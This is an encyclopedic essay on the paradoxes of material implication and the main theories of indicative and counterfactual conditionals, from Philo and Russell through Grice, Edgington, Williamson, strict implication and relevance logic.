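# The paradoxes of material implication and counterfactual reasoning

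## The material conditional and its paradoxes

The paradoxes of material implication are theorems of classical logic that sound false when stated with the English word "if". They all come from the definition of the material conditional, which logicians write p → q and read as "if p then q". It is false when the antecedent, p, is true and the consequent, q, is false, and it is true in every other case.

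The material conditional is truth-functional, meaning that its truth value depends only on whether p and q are true, not on what they are about. A four-line truth table therefore defines it completely.

| Line | p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |

The last column is also the column for "not p, or q" (¬p ∨ q), where "or" allows both.

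The conditional "if the moon is made of cheese, 2+2=4" has a false antecedent and a true consequent, so it is true by line 3. It would still be true if the moon were made of cheese, by line 1, because 2+2=4 either way. "If the moon is made of cheese, 2+2=5" is true by line 4, but only because its antecedent is false. If the moon were made of cheese, this conditional would be false by line 2. A conditional that is true merely because its antecedent is false is called vacuously true.

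The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an argument that, if "if" is truth-functional, this table is the only serious candidate. The conditional must be false on line 2, or else modus ponens (from "if p then q" and p, infer q) could lead from truths to a falsehood. For the other lines, suppose someone says of a hidden figure, "if it's a square, it has four sides". The remark is true whatever the figure is. A square puts it on line 1, an oblong on line 3 and a triangle on line 4. So a conditional is at least sometimes true on each of these lines, and a truth-functional conditional that is sometimes true on a line is always true on it. The argument's weak point is that it assumes truth-functionality.

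### Three theorems that sound false

Replacing each arrow with "not …, or …" turns every standard paradox into a disjunction whose alternatives include both a statement and its negation, so it cannot be false.

p → (q → p) becomes ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ p, which contains both p and ¬p. Read as English, the theorem has a true statement following from any supposition whatever. Sue is giving a lecture; therefore, if she had a serious accident on her way to work, she is giving a lecture.

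On the material reading, ¬p → (p → q) becomes p ∨ ¬p ∨ q, which is always true, so anything follows from supposing a falsehood. For example, from "She didn't touch the wire" we can infer "If she touched the wire, she got a shock," even if the wire was dead.

If → is the material conditional, (p → q) ∨ (q → r) is always true, because it is equivalent to ¬p ∨ q ∨ ¬q ∨ r. If q is true, the first conditional is true, and if q is false, the second is. Most people would reject both "if it rains tonight, this coin will land heads" and "if this coin lands heads, Cairo will have snow", but at least one of them must be true if they are material conditionals.

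The three formulas are true on every line of their truth tables, and classical logic is consistent with all of them in it. This distinguishes them from a paradox like the liar ("this sentence is false"), where steps that look acceptable lead to a statement and its negation, so at least one step must be rejected. The formulas are not odd if → is read strictly by its definition. From "she didn't touch the wire", it does follow that either she didn't touch it or she got a shock. They seem paradoxical only when → is translated as "if".

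Translating "if" as the material conditional also causes trouble with denials, because the negation of p → q is "p, and not q". Someone who says of an unseen figure "it's not the case that if it's a pentagon, it has six sides" seems to be right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the material reading, the speaker is wrong unless the figure is a pentagon.

Some philosophers, most famously Paul Grice, nonetheless defend the truth table as the meaning of everyday "if". *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) is the most recent such defence. Other philosophers replace the material conditional with a stronger one.

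### From Philo to Russell

The table is far older than modern logic. Philo, a Greek logician active around 300 BC, held that a conditional is false when its antecedent is true and its consequent false, and true otherwise. Ancient writers noticed the awkward results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialectical School* (2004) explains that, by day, Philo had to accept both "if it is night, it is day" and "if virtue benefits, it is day". His conditional differs slightly from the modern one because Greek logicians let a statement's truth change over time, so "if it is day, it is night" is false at noon and true at midnight. Philo's teacher Diodorus Cronus held the stricter view that a conditional is true only if it neither was nor is possible for the antecedent to be true and the consequent false. "If I walk, I move" meets this condition, but "if it is night, it is day" does not, because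 at night its antecedent is true and its consequent false.

Gottlob Frege built the truth-functional conditional into his new logic in 1879, and Bertrand Russell named it material implication. In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) listed the paradoxes as results: a false proposition implies every proposition, a true proposition is implied by every proposition, and of any two propositions, at least one implies the other. He then thought that implication could not be defined, though he accepted that "p implies q" is equivalent to "q is true or p is false". In 1908 he offered the disjunction as a definition.

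By then he had an opponent in the logician Hugh MacColl, who complained in 1908 of having spent nearly thirty years trying to convince his colleagues that a conditional and a disjunction are not the same thing. MacColl's example was the pair of statements "he is a doctor" and "he is red-haired". If one of these really implies the other, he argued, then among Englishmen either all the redheads are doctors or all the doctors are redheads.

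Russell (1908), in *'If' and 'Imply'*, answered that "he is a doctor" is neither true nor false until we know who "he" is. If "he" is Mr Smith, the two statements are "Smith is a doctor" and "Smith is red-haired". Each implies the other if Smith is both a doctor and red-haired, or neither. If he is a doctor without red hair, "Smith is red-haired" implies "Smith is a doctor", and if he has red hair but is not a doctor, "Smith is a doctor" implies "Smith is red-haired". For each man, at least one statement implies the other, but the direction can differ from man to man, so it doesn't follow that all doctors are red-haired or that all red-haired men are doctors.

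This refutes MacColl's argument as he had stated it, but the oddity remains, since few people would say that Smith's hair implies anything about his job. Russell conceded in the same reply that his sense of "imply" was not the usual one, only the one he most often had to speak of. MacColl himself proposed that p implies q when it is impossible for p to be true and q false. *Hugh MacColl and the Algebra of Strict Implication* (Read, 1999) traces C.I. Lewis's later strict implication directly to this proposal.

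### What mathematics needs from the table

Russell had a good reason to find the material conditional convenient. "Every prime greater than 2 is odd" is a claim about every whole number n, including those that are not primes greater than 2: if n is a prime greater than 2, then n is odd. The number 4 is neither prime nor odd, and the number 2 is prime but neither greater than 2 nor odd. Both have a false antecedent and a false consequent, so they fall on line 4. The number 9 is odd but not prime, so it falls on line 3. If either line read "false", then 4 or 9 would be a counterexample to an easily proved theorem. Only an even prime greater than 2 should refute the theorem, and such a number would fall on line 2.

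In a 1906 review of Hugh MacColl's *Symbolic Logic and Its Applications*, Russell called a general claim such as "every prime greater than 2 is odd" a formal implication, meaning that the material conditional holds for every value of x. The link between being prime and being odd comes from this generality, so no single instance has to supply it. "If 4 is a prime greater than 2, then 4 is odd" sounds absurd by itself but is harmless as an instance of the theorem. One drawback is that general claims about things that don't exist also come out true: every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

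According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicatives, the main defects of the material conditional do not show up in mathematics, and mathematicians can live with its remaining peculiarities. Outside mathematics, people constantly reason from suppositions they think are false, accepting some of the resulting conditionals and rejecting others.

### Indicatives and counterfactuals

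They do this most openly with counterfactuals, which mathematics hardly uses. A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something were the case that is not, or may not be. An indicative conditional leaves open whether its antecedent is true. Ernest Adams illustrated the contrast in 1970 with two sentences about the same event. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is indicative, and practically everyone accepts it because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is counterfactual. Anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone, with nobody waiting to take his place, accepts the first sentence and rejects the second.

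The material conditional cannot represent this difference. Both sentences have the antecedent "Oswald did not kill Kennedy" and the consequent "someone else killed Kennedy". If Oswald killed Kennedy and acted alone, the antecedent and consequent are both false, so both conditionals are true by line 4 of the truth table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes another sign of the difference. A speaker can deny the antecedent and then assert a counterfactual, but not an indicative. One can say "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced", but not "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced". The label "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, though, because the antecedent may be true. A doctor who says "if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" may be arguing that Jones took arsenic.

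If I never struck a match and it never lit, the material reading makes both "had I struck the match, it would have lit" and "had I struck it, it would not have lit" true. Both have false antecedents. The first has a false consequent (line 4) and the second a true one (line 3). As W.V. Quine pointed out in 1950, every counterfactual with a false antecedent is true on this reading, which makes them all useless for telling what would have happened.

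No truth table works for counterfactuals. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares "if Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" with "if Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food". The antecedent and consequent are false in both sentences, but the first sentence is false, given her views on consumerism, and the second is true. A truth function would have to give both sentences the same truth value. Nearly everyone accepts that counterfactuals are therefore not truth-functional; Silva (2023), in *Subjunctive Conditionals Are Material*, is a rare dissenter.

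### Goodman's match and the closest worlds

In 1947, Nelson Goodman asked what makes the first sentence about the match true and the second false. The obvious answer is that striking the match leads to a flame, given the laws of nature and background facts such as that the match was dry, there was oxygen in the room, and there was little wind. But it is difficult to say which facts belong to the background. They cannot be all the actual facts except that the match was not struck, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Restricting them to facts logically compatible with the striking does not help, since a match can be struck and fail to light without contradiction.

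Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the antecedent, roughly those that would still have held if the antecedent had been true. But this defines cotenability with another counterfactual, so the account is circular. Cotenability is also hard to do without. If a cautious guard will strike a match only if it is wet, and the match is in fact dry, then the actual conditions plus a striking still imply a flame. But if the guard had struck the match, it would have been wet and would not have lit.

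The best-known approach compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with a procedure for deciding whether to believe a conditional. One adds the antecedent to one's beliefs, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires, and considers whether the consequent is then true. He turned this into a truth condition, on which "If p were so, q would be so" is true if q is true in the possible world where p is true and which otherwise differs least from the actual one. David Lewis gave a similar account in his 1973 book. Its opening example, which Arregui (2025) discusses in *Counterfactuals*, is that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. On Lewis's view, this is true because they topple over in any state of affairs that resembles ours as closely as their lack of tails permits.

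The two versions treat ties differently. Stalnaker's selects a single world for each antecedent, while Lewis's allows several to be equally close. For Lewis, the counterfactual is true if some world where p and q are both true is closer to the actual world than any where p is true and q is false. He also counts it as true if there is no possible p-world, which causes separate problems. When there are closest p-worlds, rather than an endless series of ever closer ones, his condition is that q is true in all the closest ones.

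This gives the answers one would want for the match. In the nearest worlds where I strike it, the match is still dry, the room still has oxygen and the laws of nature are the same, so it lights. "It would have lit" is therefore true, and "it would not have lit" is false.

The account also explains why a true counterfactual can become false when a condition is added to its antecedent. The truth table wrongly rules this out, because a true p → q stays true whatever is added to p. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true while "if this match had spent the night in water and I had struck it, it would have lit" is false. The second counterfactual depends on more distant worlds, where the match is wet, and what happens there can differ from what happens in nearer worlds.

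Much of Goodman's problem remains, because a counterfactual's truth now depends on which similarities between worlds count. A world where I strike the match and it stays unlit is in one respect more like ours than a world where it lights, because the match never burns in ours either. We have to rank that similarity below sameness of laws, dryness and oxygen. In the example with the cautious guard, we have to rank his habits above the dryness of the match. Stalnaker acknowledged this. His conditions on the choice of world fix the logic of the conditional, but he treated the choice itself as a practical matter that the logic does not settle.

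## Grice's defence of the material conditional

Grice traced the paradoxes to the rules of conversation, not to any fault in the truth table. He argued for this in his William James lectures of 1967, and the relevant chapter, "Indicative Conditionals", reached print in 1989 in his *Studies in the Way of Words*. His argument goes as follows:

1. "If p then q" says only "not p, or q".
2. A cooperative speaker gives the strongest relevant information she has, and has evidence for what she says.
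3. "Not p" is stronger than "if p then q", because it implies the conditional and the conditional does not imply it. The same goes for q.
4. So a cooperative speaker who knew that p was false, or that q was true, would normally just say so.
5. When she asserts the conditional instead, listeners assume that she has some other evidence for it, such as a connection between p and q.

In step 5, listeners work out a conversational implicature. This is something a speaker conveys beyond what she literally says, and it depends on the assumption that she is cooperating. Grice called this particular implicature the Indirectness Condition.

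The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a speaker who knows that John is in the pub and that he never goes near libraries. When asked where John is, the speaker wants to be unhelpful without lying and says, "He's either in the pub or in the library." The listener concludes that if John isn't in the pub, he's in the library. For Grice, both the "or" sentence and the "if" sentence are true because John is in the pub, but they are misleading when said by someone who knows he is there.

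Grice explains the paradoxes the same way. "If she touched the wire, she got a shock" follows from "she didn't touch the wire", but anyone who knew that she hadn't touched it should have said that instead.

### Cancelling the suggestion

Grice had to show that the suggested connection isn't part of what "if" means. His test was whether a speaker can cancel the suggestion, that is, withdraw it without self-contradiction. Weirich (2015) gives an example in *Truth and Consequence*. If someone asks whether a student has a promising academic career and I answer that he's a snappy dresser, I suggest that he doesn't have one. I can cancel that suggestion by adding that he also has the brains for it.

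In *Grice on Indicative Conditionals*, Anjum quotes Grice's example of a speaker who says he knows just where Smith is and what he's doing, but will reveal only that if Smith is in the library, he's working. Grice thought nobody would be surprised to learn that the speaker had just looked into the library and seen Smith at work. The speaker has cancelled the suggestion that his evidence is indirect, and the conditional still seems true.

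This example proves less than Grice needed. Smith is in the library and is working, so the conditional falls on line 1 of the truth table, where many of Grice's opponents also count it as true. Conditionals with false antecedents are harder for Grice to defend. Suppose the speaker had instead seen Smith asleep at home and had no idea what he does in libraries. A listener who found this out would probably not agree that the speaker had told the truth.

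Another of Grice's examples is stronger. He imagined a convention in bridge by which a bid of five no trumps means "if I have a red king, I also have a black king". A player with no red king could make this bid honestly. Anjum objects that the convention itself creates a connection, since opponents who see a red king can infer a black one. But that inference is only modus ponens, which is also valid for the material conditional. The bridge case does seem to show that "if" can be truth-functional when players agree to use it that way, but not that it normally is.

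Another objection, from Weirich, is that listeners must know the literal meaning of the words, at least implicitly, to work out an implicature. Yet when students first see the truth table for "if", they commonly protest that it can't be what "if" means.

### The butler and the gardener

So far Grice has only explained away evidence against the truth table. The main evidence for it is the inference from "the butler or the gardener did it" to "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", which Stalnaker (1975) called the direct argument in *Indicative Conditionals*. If this form of argument is valid, "not p, or q" implies "if p, q". Almost everyone accepts that "if p, q" implies "not p, or q", so the two would be equivalent and "if" would be the material conditional.

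The inference from "A or B" to "if not A, then B" seems valid. If all I know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red, I can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is. A conditional stronger than the material conditional doesn't guarantee this. Suppose only the first ball is red. On Stalnaker's closest-world account, the closest world where it isn't red may be one where neither ball is, so the premise can be true and the conclusion false.

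But if the direct argument is valid, so is the argument from "the butler did it" to "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", because "the butler did it" implies "the butler or the gardener did it". Grice has to explain why this argument sounds absurd, and Stalnaker has to explain why the direct argument sounds convincing.

Stalnaker answers that the direct argument is reasonable but not valid. He calls an inference reasonable if anyone who accepts its premises, in a conversation where they are appropriate, is committed to its conclusion. "The butler or the gardener did it" is appropriate only if it's still possible that the gardener did it and the butler didn't. Stalnaker adds that when we use an indicative conditional, we choose the closest world from the possibilities still open in the conversation, if the antecedent is true in some of them. Once we accept the premise, the butler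 or the gardener is guilty in every open possibility. So the gardener did it in any open possibility where the butler is innocent, and we have to accept the conditional. The absurd argument fails because accepting "the butler did it" leaves no open possibility where he didn't.

Defenders of stronger conditionals need some reply of this kind because, as *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* points out, they can avoid equivalence with the material conditional only by denying that the direct argument is valid. A drawback of Stalnaker's version is that the same "if" sentence means different things as people rule possibilities out. It also doesn't cover cases where they rule nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who is 95% confident that A or B is true and 50% confident of A. That leaves 45% for B without A and 5% for neither, so she should be 90% confident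 that if not A, B. But she hasn't ruled out that neither is true, and Stalnaker doesn't explain why the closest world where A is false should probably not be one where B is false too.

Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, offers a simpler reason to doubt that the argument is valid. I wake up, see that my fairly reliable clock reads eight, and become 90% confident that it's eight o'clock. I should then be at least 90% confident that it's either eight or eleven. But I have no reason to think that if it isn't eight, it's eleven. The inference is good when I have grounds for the "or" statement beyond my belief in one of its halves. I usually do, which would explain why the inference looks valid.

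### Belief without a speaker

Edgington's main objection to Grice is that the paradoxes also arise for beliefs, where nobody is speaking and so nobody can mislead. She imagines an honest voter answering an opinion poll. He says yes to "Labour won't win" and no to "if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service". He doesn't seem to have contradicted himself, but on the material reading he has, because denying the conditional amounts to claiming that Labour will win and the next government won't dismantle the health service.

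Grice's explanation fails for "if", but it works for "or". It would be odd for someone who is sure that John is in the pub to volunteer that he is in the pub or the library, but they should still say yes if a pollster asks whether he is in one or the other.

A defender could reply that people who are certain that p is false have no use for "if p" and no reliable intuitions about it. Edgington therefore relies on antecedents that are merely unlikely. Suppose I think there is a 10% chance that Sue will get a job offer (p), and a 10% chance that she will decline it (q) if she does. The material conditional is true if she gets no offer, or if she gets one and declines:

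P(p → q) = P(not p) + P(p and q) = 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.91

Nobody with these opinions would be 91% confident that if Sue gets an offer, she'll decline it. The natural answer is 10%, the conditional probability P(q given p), or the share of p-cases in which q is true. The material conditional's probability exceeds this by P(not p) × P(not q given p), here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The gap grows as the antecedent becomes less likely.

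The same thing happens with a fair die. The probability of "If it lands even, it lands six" is surely one in three, but the material conditional has a probability of two in three, because it is true if the die lands on 1, 3, 5 or 6.

Experiments support Edgington on this point. In 2003 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over published three experiments in which participants learned how common each combination of p and q was, then judged the probability of "if p then q". For example, if a pack has one yellow circle, four yellow diamonds and 32 red cards, "if the card is yellow, it has a circle" has a probability of 33/37, or 89%, when read as a material conditional, while the conditional probability is 1/5, or 20%. About half of the participants based their judgements on the conditional probability. Most of the others used the probability of "p and q", which would be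 about 3% for this pack. The second group's judgements don't fit Edgington's view, but neither group followed the material conditional.

In an experiment that Philip Johnson-Laird and Joanna Tagart published in 1969, participants classed cards as making a conditional true, making it false or being irrelevant to it. Most participants classed cards that made the antecedent false as irrelevant, whereas on the truth table for the material conditional those cards make the conditional true.

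### Jackson's amendment

Jackson (1979), in *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, kept the truth table but gave up Grice's rule that speakers should assert the stronger statement. We're practically certain that the sun won't vanish in the next ten minutes, yet it's fine to say that if it does, the earth will go dark about eight minutes later. The rule also can't explain why statements of equal strength differ in acceptability. On the material reading, "the sun will rise tomorrow, but if it doesn't, it won't matter" and "the sun will rise tomorrow, but if it doesn't, we're all doomed" are both equivalent to "the sun will rise tomorrow", but only the first is ridiculous to say.

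Jackson proposed that "if" carries a signal of its own, much as "but" does. "Poor but honest" is true whenever "poor and honest" is, and "but" adds a signal of contrast. "If p then q" is true whenever p → q is, and "if" adds a signal that the speaker's confidence in p → q is robust, meaning that it would survive learning p. The signal is useful to listeners, who may later learn p and want to conclude q. If the speaker believed p → q only because she thought p was false, she would lose her reason for believing it when she learned p.

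Robustness depends on the probability of p → q given p. Given p, p → q is true exactly when q is, so this probability equals P(q given p). In Sue's case it is 10%, so Jackson can explain why I shouldn't say that if she gets an offer, she'll decline it.

Jackson later had to adjust his definition of robustness because of David Lewis's example, "If Reagan worked for the KGB, I'll never find out." I can reasonably say this, but if I learned that Reagan did work for the KGB, I would drop the conditional rather than conclude that I'll never find out. Jackson's 1987 version defines robustness as a high conditional probability. This fits the example, though it weakens the link between robustness and what listeners can infer.

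The amendment predicts very well what people will say, but Edgington's objection was about what they believe. On Jackson's account, I should think it 91% likely that if Sue gets an offer, she'll decline it, but I shouldn't say so. Edgington sees no evidence that anyone thinks this way. In other cases, people do recognise the difference between a false statement and an inappropriate one. "Even Gödel understood truth-functional logic" strikes us as true but badly put, because Gödel was a great logician, whereas the conditional about Sue strikes us as improbable. Jackson seems to have accepted that ordinary usage doesn't fit his truth conditions and concluded that ordinary usage is mistaken, so it is hard to see what evidence about usage could support those truth conditions.

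### Conditionals inside other sentences

The defence does worse when a conditional is part of a longer sentence. Edgington credits this proof of God's existence to W.D. Hart:

1. If there is no God, then it's not true that if I pray, my prayers will be answered.
2. I don't pray.
3. Therefore, there is a God.

The argument is valid on the material reading. Since I don't pray, "if I pray, my prayers will be answered" has a false antecedent and is therefore true. By the first premise, if there is no God, then that conditional is false. But it is true, so by modus tollens (from "if p then q" and not q, infer not p), it's false that there is no God.

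An atheist who never prays can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. On the material reading, it means that if there is no God, then I pray and my prayers go unanswered, which she thinks is false. But both atheists and believers find the premise obviously true. Grice would have to explain why we confidently accept something false, whereas his method explains why we hesitate to say things that are true.

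Grice knew that denials of conditionals were a problem. In his example, quoted by Anjum, A says that if God exists, we are free to do whatever we like, and B says that this isn't so. By the truth table, B's denial implies that God exists, but B has plainly not conceded that. Grice suggested that such denials reject the implicature instead of the literal meaning, but he admitted that he didn't know when this was allowed. Jackson's theory doesn't help, because the signal he describes applies to assertions, and the inner conditional in the prayer argument isn't asserted.

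Some embedded conditionals support the truth table, however. "If they were outside and it rained, they got wet" seems equivalent to "if they were outside, then if it rained, they got wet". In 1981 Allan Gibbard proved that if this equivalence always holds, "if" can't be stronger than the material conditional. His proof starts from "if (p → q) and p, then q", which is a logical truth. By the equivalence, "if p → q, then if p, q" is a logical truth too. Since "if" is at least as strong as →, p → q can never be true when "if p, q" is false. So anyone who thinks "if" is stronger than → must reject an equivalence that seems as obvious as the first premise of the prayer argument.

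### Williamson's fallible rule of thumb

Timothy Williamson's *Suppose and Tell* (2020) is the most developed recent defence of the truth table. Williamson accepts that we normally judge "if p, q" by supposing p and asking how likely q then seems. But he treats this as a rule of thumb that usually works and sometimes misleads us, like the shortcuts behind optical illusions. This addresses Edgington's objection because the rule governs beliefs as well as assertions. If he is right, my 10% confidence about Sue and our acceptance of the first premise about prayer are both errors that the rule produces.

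Lewis proved in 1976 that no statement could always have the probability the rule assigns, which is one reason to distrust the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short argument. Suppose some statement always had the probability P(q given p). If p → q implies the statement, then the statement is true whenever p is false. It therefore can't be improbable when p is improbable, but the Sue example requires that it can. If p → q doesn't imply the statement, then someone could be certain of p → q without being certain of the statement, but the example of the two balls requires that certainty of the first be enough for certainty of the second. Edgington accepts this result and concludes that conditionals don't state facts and are not true or false. Williamson holds that they are true or false and that the rule is at fault.

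He also points out that we accept conditionals on other people's word, which can conflict with the rule. In an example of Jackson's, Harry says that if Fred went to the concert, he went by car, because there was a transport strike. George says that if Fred went, he didn't go by car, because he refuses to use cars on principle. A listener can believe both and conclude that Fred didn't go. Yet nobody who supposes that Fred went can be confident both that he went by car and that he didn't. On the material reading the two conditionals are consistent, since both are true if Fred didn't go.

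The case for the truth table is still weaker than it looks. The direct argument about the butler also depends on supposing, since it persuades us because we suppose that he is innocent and see what follows. If supposing is too unreliable to count against the table in Sue's case, it's not clear why it should count in the table's favour here. Robert van Rooij, Karolina Krzyżanowska and Igor Douven argued in a 2023 reply to Williamson that he overlooks other explanations that fit the evidence at least as well.

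The supposed errors are also useful. Someone leaving on a trip may say, "I probably won't need to get in touch, but if I do, I'll need a phone number." She would reject "if I do, I'll manage by telepathy", although both are probably true as material conditionals. If she judged conditionals by the truth table, she couldn't use them to plan for unlikely events.

### Why the defence stops at indicatives

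Grice's defence of the material conditional doesn't extend to counterfactuals, because it depends on listeners assuming that the speaker doesn't know p to be false. Someone who says "she didn't touch the wire, but if she had, she would have got a shock" has already given the stronger information that p is false, yet the counterfactual is still informative. Edgington's *Counterfactuals* (2008) notes that philosophers who accept the truth table for indicatives, such as Jackson and Lewis, therefore have to treat counterfactuals as a different and logically stronger kind of conditional.

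That separation also creates a problem. Suppose I warn you, "If you go in there, you'll get hurt." You stay outside, the roof collapses, and I say, "You see, if you had gone in, you would have got hurt." I seem to be pointing out that my warning was right. On the material reading, the warning was true simply because you stayed outside, and it would have been true even if the roof had held.

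## Strict implication and relevance logic

Grice kept the truth table and attributed its oddities to conversation, but the American philosopher C.I. Lewis blamed the conditional itself. In work begun in 1912 and developed in *A Survey of Symbolic Logic* (1918) and, with C.H. Langford, *Symbolic Logic* (1932), he proposed what he called strict implication, in which p implies q when it is impossible for p to be true and q false. In symbols this is ¬◇(p ∧ ¬q), where ◇ means "it is possible that".

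C.I. Lewis's target was *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead derived mathematics from logical axioms. He complained that if "the axioms imply the theorems" expressed only material implication, it meant only that the axioms were false or the theorems true. *Logical Consequence as Truth-Preservation* (Read, 2003) recounts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's reply that a poor definition of "imply" doesn't stop the axioms from really implying the theorems. Lewis answered in 1917 that a proof has to establish a connection of content or meaning.

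Strict implication avoids many of the paradoxes of material implication. "If the moon is made of cheese, Paris is in Germany" is true as a material conditional, because the moon isn't made of cheese. It is false as a strict conditional, because the moon could have been made of cheese while Paris stayed in France. But "if the moon is made of cheese, 2+2=4" is still true as a strict conditional. Since 2+2=4 can't be false, it can't be false while the moon is made of cheese.

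Strict implication has two paradoxes of its own. Every statement strictly implies any necessary statement, and an impossible statement strictly implies every statement, so "if 2+2=5, the moon is made of cheese" is true when read as a strict implication. In both cases, the implication holds even if the two statements are unrelated in content.

*Relevant Logic* (Read, 1988) shows that the paradoxes of strict implication affect ordinary arguments too. Suppose Roy says that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, and Crispin says it's false. We would reject both "if Crispin is right, so is Roy" and "if the conjecture is true, Crispin is right". But the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false. If we hold fixed what each man said and read the conditionals as strict implications, the first is vacuously true if the conjecture is true,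 and the second is vacuously true if it's false.

### From a contradiction to anything

In 1914 C.I. Lewis suggested that anyone who disliked these results could weaken one of his axioms. By 1918 he had decided that the results were sound, and in 1932 he and Langford gave a short argument for explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement.

| Line | Statement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
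| 1 | p and not-p | Assumption |
| 2 | p | Simplification, from 1 |
| 3 | not-p | Simplification, from 1 |
| 4 | p or q | Addition, from 2 |
| 5 | q | Disjunctive syllogism, from 3 and 4 |

Simplification lets us infer one half of an "and" statement, and addition lets us join any alternative to an established statement with "or". Disjunctive syllogism lets us eliminate one alternative and conclude the other. Since the added alternative can be anything, these rules together let us derive any statement from a contradiction, a result called explosion. Someone who rejects explosion has to reject one of the rules or deny that the steps can be chained together.

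The English scholar Alexander Neckam gave this argument around 1200. He reasoned that if Socrates is a man and is not a man, then Socrates is a man or a stone, and since Socrates is not a man, he is a stone. Neckam added that one can show in the same way that Socrates is a goat, a rose or a lily.

The paradox about necessary statements follows by contraposition (from "p implies q", infer "not-q implies not-p"). If "p and not-p" implies every statement, then every statement implies that "p and not-p" is false.

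The logician Arthur Prior concluded that impossible statements have an inner connection with all others, since we can derive anything from them. But Read objects that this assumes the derivation is correct. C.I. Lewis's argument shows what we have to accept if we keep all the rules it uses, but critics can take it as a reason to reject one of them.

### Counterpossibles

The closest-world account of counterfactuals has the same problem. In David Lewis's version, every counterpossible (a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true) is vacuously true, whatever its consequent.

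Daniel Nolan gave a well-known counterexample in 1997. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, meaning he had constructed a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. On David Lewis's account, both conditionals are true.

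Nolan's solution is to add impossible worlds, where things that could not be true are true. In the closest worlds where Hobbes secretly squares the circle, the children know nothing about it and don't care. Nolan also suggests that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, so the verdicts on ordinary counterfactuals don't change.

David Lewis had defended vacuous truth in his 1973 book. He wrote that one may shrug at a supposition that makes no sense and say that if it were so, anything you like would be true. Mathematicians also assert pairs of counterpossibles with opposite consequents. If there were a largest prime n, then n! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to n divides it. It would also not be prime, because it is larger than n. Both conditionals seem right, and together they show that there is no largest prime. David Lewis thought that a theory has to explain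 why the counterfactuals we want to assert are true, but not why the ones we don't want to assert are false. This view has the same weakness as Grice's defence, because we think it's false that the children would have cared, and don't merely avoid saying it.

Timothy Williamson attributes that belief to a rule of thumb. When we accept "if p were so, q would be so", we automatically reject "if p were so, q would not be so". This is reliable when p is possible, but he thinks we mistakenly do the same when p is impossible. He also argues that apparent examples of false counterpossibles are unconvincing on reflection. A pupil who thinks he answered "13" to "what is 5+7?" might say, "if 5+7 were 13, I would have got that right", and reject "I would have got that wrong". But if 5+7 were 13, then 5+6 would be 12, and by further subtractions 0 would be 1, so a pupil with no right answers would have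 one.

Williamson's third argument concerns names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. If some counterpossibles are false, it seems that "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus" should be one of them. Yet replacing the last word with "Hesperus" gives a conditional that seems true. Williamson objects that counterfactuals are about the planet, so switching between its names shouldn't change whether the conditional is true.

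Francesco Berto, Rohan French, Graham Priest and David Ripley replied in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2018) that some counterpossibles are true and others false, and that the choice of name can matter when the supposition is impossible. The proof about primes is compatible with this view, because it needs only the counterpossibles that the mathematician derives to be true, not all of them. The pupil can give a similar answer, because the subtraction argument assumes that the rest of arithmetic would stay the same if 5+7 were 13, and someone who believes in impossible worlds can deny that.

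Denying that counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are all vacuously true complicates their logic. If there are worlds for every impossibility, there are some where "p and q" is true and p is not, so even "if p and q were so, p would be so" depends on which worlds are closest. Vacuous truth is simpler, but it makes counterfactuals useless for comparing the results of an impossible supposition. A mathematician before 1882 could sensibly ask what would happen if someone squared the circle, and an agent faces a similar question about an action it provably won't take.

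### Keeping track of assumptions

Relevance logicians return to C.I. Lewis's demand for a connection of content. In 1956 the German logician Wilhelm Ackermann proposed a "rigorous implication" that leaves out p → (q → p), since the truth of p has nothing to do with whether q is logically connected to p. Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed his idea into relevance logic and published the first volume of their *Entailment* in 1975. Their main systems are R, for relevant implication, and E, for entailment, which also requires the connection to be necessary.

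In both systems, someone who proves "if p then q" by assuming p and deriving q has to use p in the derivation. Anderson and Belnap enforce this by numbering each assumption and attaching to every line the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. MacFarlane (2016), in *Relevance Logic*, shows how the numbers block the usual proof of p → (q → p):

| Line | Statement | Assumptions used |
|---|---|---|
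| 1 | p | 1 |
| 2 | q | 2 |
| 3 | p, repeated from line 1 | 1 |
| 4 | q → p | Not allowed, because line 3 does not use assumption 2 |

Classical logicians allow line 4 and then drop assumption 1 to get p → (q → p). By contrast, p → ((p → q) → q) is provable in R. From p (assumption 1) and p → q (assumption 2) we derive q, which depends on both, so we can drop assumption 2 and then assumption 1.

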